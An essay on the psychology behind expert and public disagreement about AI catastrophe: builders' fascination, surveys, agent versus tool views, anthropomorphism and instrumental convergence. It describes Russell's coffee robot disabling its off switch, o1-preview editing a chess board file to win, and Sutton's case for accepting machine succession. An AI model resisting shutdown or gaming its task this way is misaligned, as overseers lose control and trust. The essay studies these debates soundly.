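The sweetness of the problem changed what Oppenheimer was willing to do, but not how dangerous he thought the weapon was. Hinton said much the same about himself in 2015, when a reporter for The New Yorker heard him tell the philosopher Nick Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When he left Google in 2023, The New York Times reported that he used to answer such questions by paraphrasing Oppenheimer but no longer did.

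Anyone who infers from a builder's work that he must think it safe should keep these two men in mind.

### Machines as successors

Other builders expect machines to take humanity's place and do not mind. The expectation goes back at least to 1863, when the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors and would in time find themselves "the inferior race". Butler, perhaps not entirely seriously, called for the destruction of every machine. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, instead welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, who would carry on its culture without human bodies. In a later book he advised people to give these children every advantage and then bow out.

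Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to invent *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, defends a similar view. In a 2023 talk he said that people should prepare for succession rather than resist it. He gave three reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no single authority runs the world, so none could call a halt. He also expected researchers to work out eventually how intelligence works and to continue past the human level. Finally, he argued that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. Sutton concluded that succession is inevitable, and that people can choose whether to take pride in the machines as their offspring or to be horrified by them as strangers.

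Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of these steps, but unlike him, Sutton doesn't necessarily regard the result as a catastrophe. Sutton relies heavily on comparing the machines to children. But parents usually survive the arrival of their children, and children come to share many human values because they have a human body and a human upbringing. Nobody has shown that people would survive the arrival of such machines, or that the machines would come to share many human values.

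Moravec and Sutton's talk of offspring suggests that McCorduck's armchair psychologists were partly right. Both men think of machines as children, although neither shows any sign of wanting to do without women.

### What psychologists have measured

The psychologist Robert White argued in 1959 that people and other animals take pleasure in having an effect on their surroundings, apart from any need for food, safety or sex. He called this drive *effectance*. His evidence included experiments in which monkeys kept taking mechanical puzzles apart without any reward, and babies who repeat whatever makes a toy move. White was not writing about AI, but programming supplies this pleasure in an unusually pure form, as Weizenbaum's young men had found. The theory applies less clearly to a machine that acts independently, since part of the thrill is that the machine does something its maker did not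 directly cause.

The other finding is the *IKEA effect*, the tendency to overvalue what one has made oneself, which Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named in 2012. In one of their experiments, people who had assembled a plain storage box offered an average of 78 cents for it, while people who had only inspected a finished one offered 48 cents. In another, people valued their own clumsy origami almost as highly as other people valued an expert's, and they expected others to share their opinion. The effect disappeared when people failed to finish the object or took it apart.

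The experiment involved storage boxes, which pose no danger, so applying its result to AI takes some guesswork. Builders who think too well of what they have made might overrate its safety. They might equally overrate its capability, which would make it more frightening. The IKEA effect therefore gives some support to both of the critics' accusations.

### Five people and three hypotheses

There are three ways in which fascination might affect somebody's estimate of the risk.

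- **It makes builders underrate the danger.** People absorbed in building AI should then worry less than equally informed people who are not, and should worry more once they stop.
- **It makes builders and alarmed insiders alike overrate the machine's power.** Both groups should then expect more from AI than equally informed people who feel no such attraction.
- **It breeds a dread of losing control.** The people most drawn to independent machines should then be the ones who fear them most.

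Five famous people are a bad sample, and biographies can't establish causes. But they can rule out the simplest version of each hypothesis.

Yudkowsky grew up on science fiction. In a 1996 essay, written when he was a teenager, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, to end disease, hunger and death. In 2000 he co-founded the institute that later became MIRI to hasten superintelligence. He later said he had assumed that if there is a real right and wrong, a superintelligence would discover it and act accordingly. In the early 2000s he came to think that a machine, however intelligent, would pursue whatever goals its construction gave it, but for years afterwards he still hoped to build a safe one.

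The young Yudkowsky fits the first hypothesis well. But he became worried while he still meant to carry out the project, so giving it up can't have been the cause. His idea of the machine's power hasn't changed much either. He expected it to transform the world when he wanted to hurry it along, and he still does now that he wants to ban it. He may have overrated AI throughout, as the second hypothesis holds, but that wouldn't explain why he changed sides, whereas an argument about goals does.

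Hinton's change went the other way. In 2015 he already expected people to misuse AI, but he thought human-level machines would not arrive before 2070. By 2023 he thought they might be much closer. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it all almost at once, which brains cannot do. For most of his career he was fascinated by AI but had modest expectations of it, which is evidence against the idea that fascination alone makes builders overestimate their machines. A skeptic could argue that success eventually made him overestimate them, and that may be true, but it would not settle whether his point about copying is correct.

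LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s and has spent his career on the same kind of machine, yet he is calm about it, which counts against the idea that fascination leads to fear. He is also weaker evidence than he seems for the hypothesis that builders underrate danger, because part of his calm comes from his low opinion of today's language models, including those Meta built while he was its chief AI scientist. The IKEA effect, the tendency to overvalue what one has helped make, would predict a higher opinion. A stronger criticism is that he overrates his own preferred design, in which set objectives and guardrails keep the machine safe. He may, but it is just as possible that a safety researcher overrates a favourite method of alignment.

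Sutton fits none of the three. He expects machines to become more powerful than people and take over from them, so he can hardly be ignoring the loss of control, but he doesn't dread it. If fascination has affected him, it has affected his values.

Weizenbaum is the strongest counterexample to the idea that builders fall in love with their creations. He knew that his program ELIZA understood nothing, and he was shocked that other people thought it did. His secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists proposed using such programs for treatment. Weizenbaum came to fear that people would hand over decisions that call for human judgement and depend on large programs that nobody understood any longer. He did dread a loss of control, but one that could come about through weak machines and credulous people, without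 superintelligence.

### Insiders and outsiders

People who are fascinated by AI may want to ban it, want to hurry it, or expect no trouble from it, so fascination is a poor explanation for why some people are concerned and others are skeptical. It might better explain the difference between insiders and outsiders. Hinton, Sutton, Yudkowsky and LeCun all think that machines will eventually surpass people, though LeCun expects this to take a different kind of machine. Many outsiders doubt that it will happen at all.

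The largest survey of AI researchers offers some support for this. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). One would expect this pattern if believing that AI is powerful made some people eager and others afraid. These are differences between groups, so they don't show that any individual was both.

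Højer and colleagues similarly found that researchers who aimed to create intelligent technology were more likely than the rest to call the language models of the time intelligent. Only 29% of the whole sample did, and people who gave "AI" as their main field were among the most doubtful.

Neither result shows that fascination distorts judgement. People who think machine intelligence is possible have more reason to try to build it than people who think it is a fantasy, so the belief may come before the career. The same applies to the companies. Coxon and Hubinger both chose to work at Anthropic, and people who expect little from AI seldom apply to a company that hopes to build superintelligence. Colleagues selected in this way would agree about AI's power even if they all judged it soberly.

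O'Donovan and colleagues themselves, however, take their findings as support for the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people close to a technology are less certain about it than people one step away. Only 3.4% of the researchers who described their greatest worry named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use and 8.8% misinformation. If so, enchantment would be more common among commentators and investors than among researchers.

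The survey is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and regards widespread fake news as certain could reasonably name fake news instead of extinction. More than three-quarters of the sample worked at universities or research organisations, and O'Donovan and colleagues did not measure how close anyone was to the most advanced systems. Only about 5% of the people they invited completed the questionnaire. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much. That could be because building AI makes people underrate the danger, but their salaries could have the same effect.

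Another explanation is that many of the builders who are not worried had never thought about the danger. In *Interviews*, 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates presented the main arguments to them, and five or six months later 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. They may have exaggerated the effect to please the interviewer, and a lasting effect may be small. Still, if love of the work had kept them from seeing the danger, a single conversation should not have made a difference to half of them.

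## Seeing AI as an agent or as a tool

Two researchers who know equally much about AI and are equally fascinated by it can still imagine a far more capable system differently. On the *agent view*, the system will have its own goals and pursue them whether or not its makers approve. On the *tool view*, it will be software that people direct and can switch off, like a very good search engine.

AI companies often call their products "agents", but their executives can still think of them as tools, because the customer sets the task and can cancel it. The two views differ over whether a much more capable system would still stick to the task it was set and let people cancel it.

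### What AI experts believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) examines which beliefs go together with concern about AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on the most common objections that researchers raised in 42 of Gates's interviews. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement and the average rating in each group. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

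| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
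| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

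Respondents who thought that catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals, and that people can always turn them off. Respondents who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these two clusters of belief "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". These beliefs also varied with whether respondents wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon gave the statement about turning AIs off an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

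The clusters are groups of beliefs, and they don't show that experts fall into two camps. Since 43% of respondents called the risks overstated and 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The names of the clusters also make agency sound more divisive than it was. Safety researchers and academics differed by only 0.36 on whether AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and about half of all respondents expected such drives. The two groups were much further apart on whether people can always turn AIs off (1.29 against 2.93), so the larger disagreement seems to be about whether people could stop a machine that misbehaved.

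The safety researchers' averages are based on very few people, probably seven, since all nine averages are multiples of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single Cambridge fellowship, which also funded Field's work. The response rate was about 10%, so the sample may also overrepresent people who already cared about the subject.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

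Field also asked how well people knew ideas from AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*, the claim that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with these ideas. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

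The evidence for this is thin. People familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only roughly 5% of the variation in that belief. Among people who knew the idea, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Only about two dozen people knew it, so that gap comes to about three answers. The gap was wider for *scalable oversight*, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew that idea, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

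Even a strong correlation would not show that reading makes people worry, because people who already worry have a reason to read about AI safety. The safety researchers are both worried and well read, so they could account for much of the correlation by themselves.

Field's survey included an experiment on whether reading a warning about AI changes people's views. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None of the warnings had a statistically clear effect. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also a weaker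 test than one of Gates's conversations, which seem to have had more effect.

A skeptic could reverse Field's explanation. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the other respondents about standard machine-learning ideas, so perhaps they worry because they don't understand the systems well enough. Seven people are too few to support that conclusion, but Field's explanation relies on the same kind of inference.

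### Why people see minds in things

People may also come to see AI as an agent without any argument, because they readily see minds in things that have none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. The shapes had no faces or voices, but their movement led all but one of the students to describe them as living beings, usually people. In a typical account, the large triangle was a bully who fought the small one and chased the circle.

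The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie has argued that the habit of seeing things as agents makes sense because missing a real agent is worse than imagining one. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses a moment, but one who mistakes a bear for a boulder may be killed. If Guthrie is right, people will see agents too often.

Language has an even stronger effect than movement. The *ELIZA effect*, named after Weizenbaum's program, is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies look human. The reaction of Weizenbaum's secretary suggests that knowing where a program came from does little to prevent this.

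Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three factors determine how readily people attribute human qualities to things. The first is how easily knowledge about people comes to mind, which depends partly on how much the thing resembles a person. The second is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings, a form of the effectance drive that White described. The third is the wish for company, so lonely people should attribute human qualities to things more readily. In a later study by Waytz and colleagues, people whose computers often malfunctioned were more likely to say that the computers had minds of their own.

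People are likely to see a chatbot as an agent because it writes like a person, behaves unpredictably and is always available to talk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds two further causes, the setting in which people meet an AI system and the words they use to describe it. Even engineers can't fully predict a model's behaviour, so they too have a reason to talk about what it wants and believes. Talking this way is a mistake only if it leads them to predict the wrong behaviour.

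This tendency varies too much to sort people neatly into two camps. According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), the same person may see a mind in an AI system in one context and deny it in another. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that people attribute some *agency* (the ability to plan and act) to AI, but less *experience* (the ability to feel).

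### Does seeing a mind in AI make people fear it?

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested whether people find AI more threatening after reading about an AI that acts independently or one that has feelings. They told American adults about Corion, an imaginary smart assistant. In one version, Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze came in and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. In another, it could not turn itself on. Other participants read that Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, or that it felt nothing. Participants then rated statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people" on a seven-point scale.

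Across four experiments with 2,702 people, making Corion autonomous raised ratings of harm in all three experiments that varied its autonomy, while giving it feelings raised them in only one of three. The effects were small. In the first experiment, people rated the autonomous version's autonomy at about 75 out of 100, compared with about 12 for the non-autonomous version, but they rated its harm only about half a point higher. In the largest experiment, autonomy accounted for 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm. Making Corion autonomous did not make people more willing to ban advanced AI in any of the experiments.

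Giving Corion feelings alarmed people less reliably than giving it autonomy. This counts against the view that people fear AI because they imagine a human being inside it, since moods and pleasures are at least as human as the ability to choose one's own goals. The experimenters told participants that Corion was autonomous, so the participants did not misperceive it. An AI that chooses its own goals may well be more dangerous than one that can't, so people who fear autonomy could be responding to a real danger. The experiments also provide little evidence about experts, who base their judgments on more than a one-paragraph description.

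### The projection argument

Steven Pinker has offered the best-known diagnosis of the agent view. In Pinker's words, fear of an AI takeover is "a projection of alpha male's psychology onto the very concept of intelligence". His argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Humans have an urge to dominate because natural selection favoured it in their ancestors.
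3. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, and people choose their goals.
4. So a superintelligent AI would not want to dominate people unless somebody built it to.
5. People who expect it to want this are attributing their own species' psychology to a machine.

Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes a passage containing the first step. For the second, the introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him blaming despots on evolved, testosterone-sensitive brain circuits in one species of primate. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make much the same case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, using evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest mate. Zador and LeCun infer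 that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The step about natural selection is weaker now than when Pinker and LeCun first made the argument. Today's language models did not evolve, but they learned from the writing of humans, who did, and much of that writing is about people who want power or fear death. A model might pick up these motives by imitation, or it might only learn to write about them without having them.

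Some evidence supports the diagnosis in step 5. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that human-like conceptions of AI prevail. Many of the papers link the loss of control to AI consciousness or self-awareness, and one predicts that AI will develop motivations once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Pinker's charge seems fair against papers like that. But Bareis and colleagues left out books and blogs, which they say dominate the debate, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on AI being conscious or fearing death.

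The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that the projection comes from business rather than biology. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discusses an example of Elon Musk's, in which an AI whose job is to pick strawberries ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence is such a vague idea that people could picture it in almost any form.
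2. Technologists picture something that pursues one target without limit and destroys whatever is in the way.
3. Their own companies behave like that.
4. So they are describing themselves.

*Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017) quotes Chiang as saying that a superintelligence could as easily be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on incomprehensible theorems. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his conclusion that Silicon Valley's capitalists have unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

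Chiang doesn't show that this striking resemblance explains the fear. Wiener and Butler had similar fears long before, and neither ran a technology company. Nobody seems to have tested either proposed cause, for instance by checking whether domineering people or ruthless executives expect an AI takeover more than others do.

### Self-preservation without an instinct

The concerned reply that a machine could resist people without any urge to dominate them. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the argument in 2008, and Bostrom later gave instrumental convergence its name:

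1. A system chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal.
2. For almost any goal, the system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and has more money, energy or computing power.
3. A sufficiently capable system will work this out.
4. So it will protect itself and gather resources unless something in its goals or its surroundings prevents it.

Russell's favourite example is a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose it has a 90% chance of succeeding if it stays on, but a 10% chance of being switched off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Disabling the switch raises that to 90%. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death or desire to rule anyone.

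This reply is consistent with Pinker's first step, that intelligence doesn't determine goals. Bostrom accepts that step and concludes that a superintelligence might devote itself to something as pointless as making paperclips. The reply also lets people worried about AI use Chiang's comparison with corporations. A company has no biological drives, yet one founded to sell soap will try to stay in business and accumulate capital. A skeptic can answer that companies do this because the people in them are ambitious.

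Some readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complain that Pinker shows no familiarity with instrumental convergence. But he does answer the paperclip example. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him as saying that a system that pursued one goal and ignored every other would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build one and give it power.

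The first half of this answer only partly works. A robot that also cares about people's safety might leave its switch alone, but adding more goals doesn't help, because a robot can achieve most goals more easily while it is running. The second half assumes that the people in charge will be sensible, and Pinker has since become less sure of that. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he conceded in an open letter in September 2026 that he had not foreseen how recklessly AI companies would release their products. He still thinks the paperclip scenario confuses intelligence with dominance, but he now counts AI agents without proper constraints among the real dangers.

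A more technical answer is that the coffee robot resists being switched off only because it is certain about what it should do. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed a machine that is unsure what people want. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the machine's owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the machine acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner stops only the harmful action, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the machine does best by letting the owner decide. This advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more certain, or if the owner often decides badly. Nobody has yet shown how to build a highly capable system that reliably reasons this way.

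Skeptics can also object that a system need not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Taking over the world would help a person get coffee, but nobody attempts it for that reason, because it is difficult and dangerous and there are easier ways to get coffee. A system with a small task and a deadline would have equally little reason to try. Instrumental convergence is most worrying for systems that pursue large goals over long periods and consider any means of reaching them, which companies may or may not build.

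People who disagree about whether AI is an agent can easily be thinking of different systems, as two of Field's respondents show. One wrote that language models are "non-agential" and have no objectives of their own. Another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. Both could be right, since the warnings may also concern other systems that do have objectives.

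### Mistaking an agent for a tool

People can misperceive a system by seeing a mind where there is none, or by failing to notice that it is pursuing a goal. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word *anthropodenial* for the refusal to see human-like traits in animals that have them. Something similar could happen with machines. Pauketat and colleagues mention an "AI effect", in which people try to keep humans distinct from machines that share human attributes. People who feel this way would find the tool view comforting whether or not it is correct. As with Pinker's point about alpha males, though, nobody has shown that this motive explains what skeptical AI experts believe.

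Picturing AI as human can also make people less careful. In *Domination*, Butterick argues that the humanoid robots on the covers of books about superintelligence repeat the flattering story that people made the machine in their own image and therefore control it. An AI's friendly manner may have a similar effect by winning people's trust. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) concerns chatbots that help with decisions such as investments. It starts from the hypothesis that seeing a chatbot as human-like changes how risky a decision seems, without specifying whether the decision seems more or less risky.

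Guthrie's hiker loses almost nothing by stepping round a boulder to be safe. Treating a system as an agent just in case could do far more harm if it meant halting AI research, since some medical treatments might never be developed. People who disagree about how much would be lost will disagree about which mistake to risk, even if they see the machine in the same way.

### A chess program that "wants" to win

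In 1971 the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to explain when it makes sense to treat a machine as an agent. His *intentional stance* means assuming that a thing has beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what it believes will satisfy those desires. He thought people should adopt the stance when it gives good predictions, regardless of what is going on inside the machine.

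Suppose someone attacks a strong chess program's queen. A person who sees the program as an agent will predict that it will save the queen or get something better in exchange, and will nearly always be right. Working through the code could in principle give the same prediction, but it would take far too long. Seeing the program as an agent is even more reliable for predicting how the game will end. A beginner can be almost certain that the program will win without being able to guess its next move.

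If the beginner reaches for the plug, the program does nothing, though a human opponent who badly wanted to win would object. The program chooses only among legal chess moves, and none of them protects a power cable. It also never tries to get a faster processor, although one would help it win. The tool view predicts all of this correctly. Instrumental convergence doesn't apply to the program, because its goal is limited to winning on the board and it has no information about plugs or processors.

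The two views start to differ when a system has information about more than the board. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several language models to beat a strong chess engine and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. OpenAI's model o1-preview sometimes edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces so that it would be winning.

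On the tool view, the problem was a careless instruction. Nobody had told the model to win by legal moves, and it had been given access to the file, so clearer rules and tighter permissions should solve the problem. LeCun interprets the hacking by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 similarly. On the agent view, the model looked for any means that would work, so more capable models will find means that the rule-makers overlooked, and may eventually treat the off switch as an obstacle to get around.

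The edited file fits both accounts. A better test would be to tighten the rules and permissions, then give the same task to increasingly capable models. If the tool view is right, the tighter restrictions should keep working, but if the agent view is right, each new model should be more likely to find a way around them.

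## Fear, denial, incentives and group loyalty

Someone who blames the edited chess file on a careless instruction may suspect that anyone alarmed by it has watched too many films. The alarmed person may suspect that the other has a salary to protect. Most explanations of this kind come in pairs, one for each side, and it is easy to accept one and dismiss the other. The three tests guard against this by checking whether anyone has measured the cause, whether it is independent of the truth, and whether it applies to both sides.

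### Dread and denial

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why people fear some hazards far more than one would expect from the number of deaths they cause. In 1979 he and his colleagues published several groups' rankings of thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students put nuclear power first, while professional risk assessors, whose rankings roughly followed yearly deaths, put it twentieth. Slovic later found that the public reacts more to *dread*, which is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. Hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to take effect also worry people more.

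An AI takeover would score near the top on all of this, and films have made it easy to picture. Members of the public may therefore fear it more than the evidence warrants. This is less clear for people who know the subject well, since the experts Slovic studied paid little attention to dread. Slovic also thought people could reasonably mind a hazard more for being uncontrollable and catastrophic, so whether dread of AI is reasonable depends partly on whether AI is such a hazard, which the two sides dispute.

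Vivid fiction is supposed to make AI catastrophe seem more likely through the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. But no AI takeover has ever happened, so the same habit could make people complacent. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites an argument that the heuristic leads people to neglect new kinds of risk. Films may even strengthen skepticism, because a warning that reminds people of *The Terminator* is easy to dismiss as silly. Nobody seems to have checked whether concerned experts watched more of these films growing up than skeptical ones did.

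People who fear an AI catastrophe have two further explanations for why others are calm. One is avoidance. People find the thought that their children may not grow up so unpleasant that they look for reasons to reject it. The other is *normalcy bias*, the assumption that life will go on much as before. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment that fits the second explanation. Researchers surveyed 2,440 American adults and told some of them that advanced AI might come soon. This made those people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but it hardly changed when they expected job losses or how much they supported retraining and a universal basic income. However, a sensible person might not revise their view of the whole economy because of a few paragraphs in a survey. The experiment was also about jobs, which people may find easier to think about than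 extinction.

Skeptics can attribute alarm about AI to gloom, just as concerned people can attribute skepticism to denial. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes expert alarm to a general foreboding about the future combined with motivated reasoning. It relies on the psychologist Tali Sharot's finding that people tend to be optimistic about their own lives and gloomier about society. Since this tendency is general, it should affect LeCun as much as Hinton, and can't explain why Hinton is alarmed and LeCun isn't.

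Schubert and colleagues also found that, among 183 Americans, the more optimistic people were in general, the worse they thought human extinction would be (a correlation of 0.32). Their view of how bad extinction would be correlated more strongly, at 0.51, with how good they expected the future to be if humanity survived. These results don't fit the picture of the gloomy doomer well, and they suggest that a horror of extinction can come from high hopes. They don't refute the post, though, because they concern how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is.

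### What surveys of the public have found

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked directly about fear of an AI takeover in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. In June 2023 they surveyed 402 US residents aged 18 to 65 through Prolific, an online research panel. About half talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes first (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Those who were more neurotic or lonelier tended to view AI's effects on society less favourably, while those who were more agreeable, more sociable or more at home with technology tended to view them more favourably.

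Neuroticism is the best candidate so far for a measured cause that has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. It passes the third test only if it applies in both directions. If a nervous temperament makes people overestimate the danger, an unusually calm one may make them underestimate it, and the survey can't show which group judged correctly. The findings also don't carry over to experts. Hinton and Yudkowsky are far more familiar with technology than most people, and in this sample familiarity went with a favourable view.

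Someone can also disagree with "I worry" and still think the risk is fairly high. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people how likely humanity was to die out this century from any cause. The median answer was 5% in two American samples and 15% in a Chinese one, though the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. These people carry on with their lives, but they don't seem to be in denial, because they give extinction a substantial probability.

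When asked about it alone, 63% of Americans in one sample agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction should be society's very highest priority. But another sample ranked it sixth out of eight issues, just behind law and order and just ahead of transport. The median American thought the probability of extinction this century would have to be 30% for preventing it to be the highest priority. In an experiment with 1,000 people, Coleman and colleagues lowered this median threshold from 20% to 9.5% by first asking about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million, but people were no more willing to prioritize preventing extinction over healthcare or education.

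People don't seem to set their priorities by their own probability estimates. This somewhat supports the charge that the public doesn't take the danger seriously, but it isn't evidence that skeptics reach low estimates by avoiding fear. The estimates may also be unreliable. In an earlier study that asked about timing, only 3.1% of people expected extinction within a hundred years.

People also differ over why extinction would be bad. Schubert and colleagues tested this with three outcomes adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They asked whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Anyone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad, because it also destroys humanity's whole future, should choose the last two. Of the 213 Britons who had ranked the outcomes in the expected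 order, only 23% did. The figure was 44% when the question was about zebras instead of humans, apparently because people thought less about the victims' suffering. It was 77% when participants were told that humanity would have a wonderful future if it survived.

They then put the original question to people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 thought extinction uniquely bad without being prompted. The difference is very large, even for such a small sample. This view helps explain why someone would devote a career to a 5% risk, but not why they would think the risk was 50%.

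Surveys of how politics, gender and trust relate to views of AI mostly measure attitudes to AI in general. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which older people, people with less education and political conservatives were more apprehensive. According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), women tend to worry more than men, and people who trust government, science and the media accept AI more easily.

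Worry about losing control of AI may not differ by gender in the same way. The data in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) come from nearly 5,000 people, about 52% of them women. Women made up 57% of the people who named mental health as a risk of AI, but only 51% of those who named loss of human agency, the item closest to loss of control. That item shows almost no gender gap.

Genes may also have some influence. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Born to Fear the Machine?*, compared 162 Chinese pairs of identical and fraternal twins and found that negative attitudes toward robots and other AI agents are partly heritable. Some genetic influences affected both how much people valued authority and how anxious they were about losing control of AI. Nobody inherits information about alignment, so the inherited part of this anxiety doesn't depend on whether the danger is real. But heritability describes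 differences between people, so genes that make some people more anxious than average also leave others calmer than average, and neither group has a better claim to be right.

In *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025), 664 engineering students estimated p(doom), and their answers varied with socioeconomic status. The students used a Wikipedia definition that mentions only "catastrophic outcomes", so some may have been thinking of events much milder than extinction.

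### Money, attention and careers

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and now invests in new AI companies, gives the fullest list of motives for alarm in his letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He writes that companies training large models have lobbied for rules that would burden their competitors, including those that release their models openly. He says some entrepreneurs talk up the danger to attract investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Alarm also brings attention and lets companies and legislators present themselves as saviours. New regulations would also create customers for businesses that help AI developers comply with them.

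Ng also describes how a moderate might become an alarmist without meaning to deceive anyone. Someone makes a mild statement about AI's dangers, gets praise and attention, and makes a stronger one. *Commitment and consistency bias*, the pressure people feel to stay consistent with what they have said, then makes it hard to go back.

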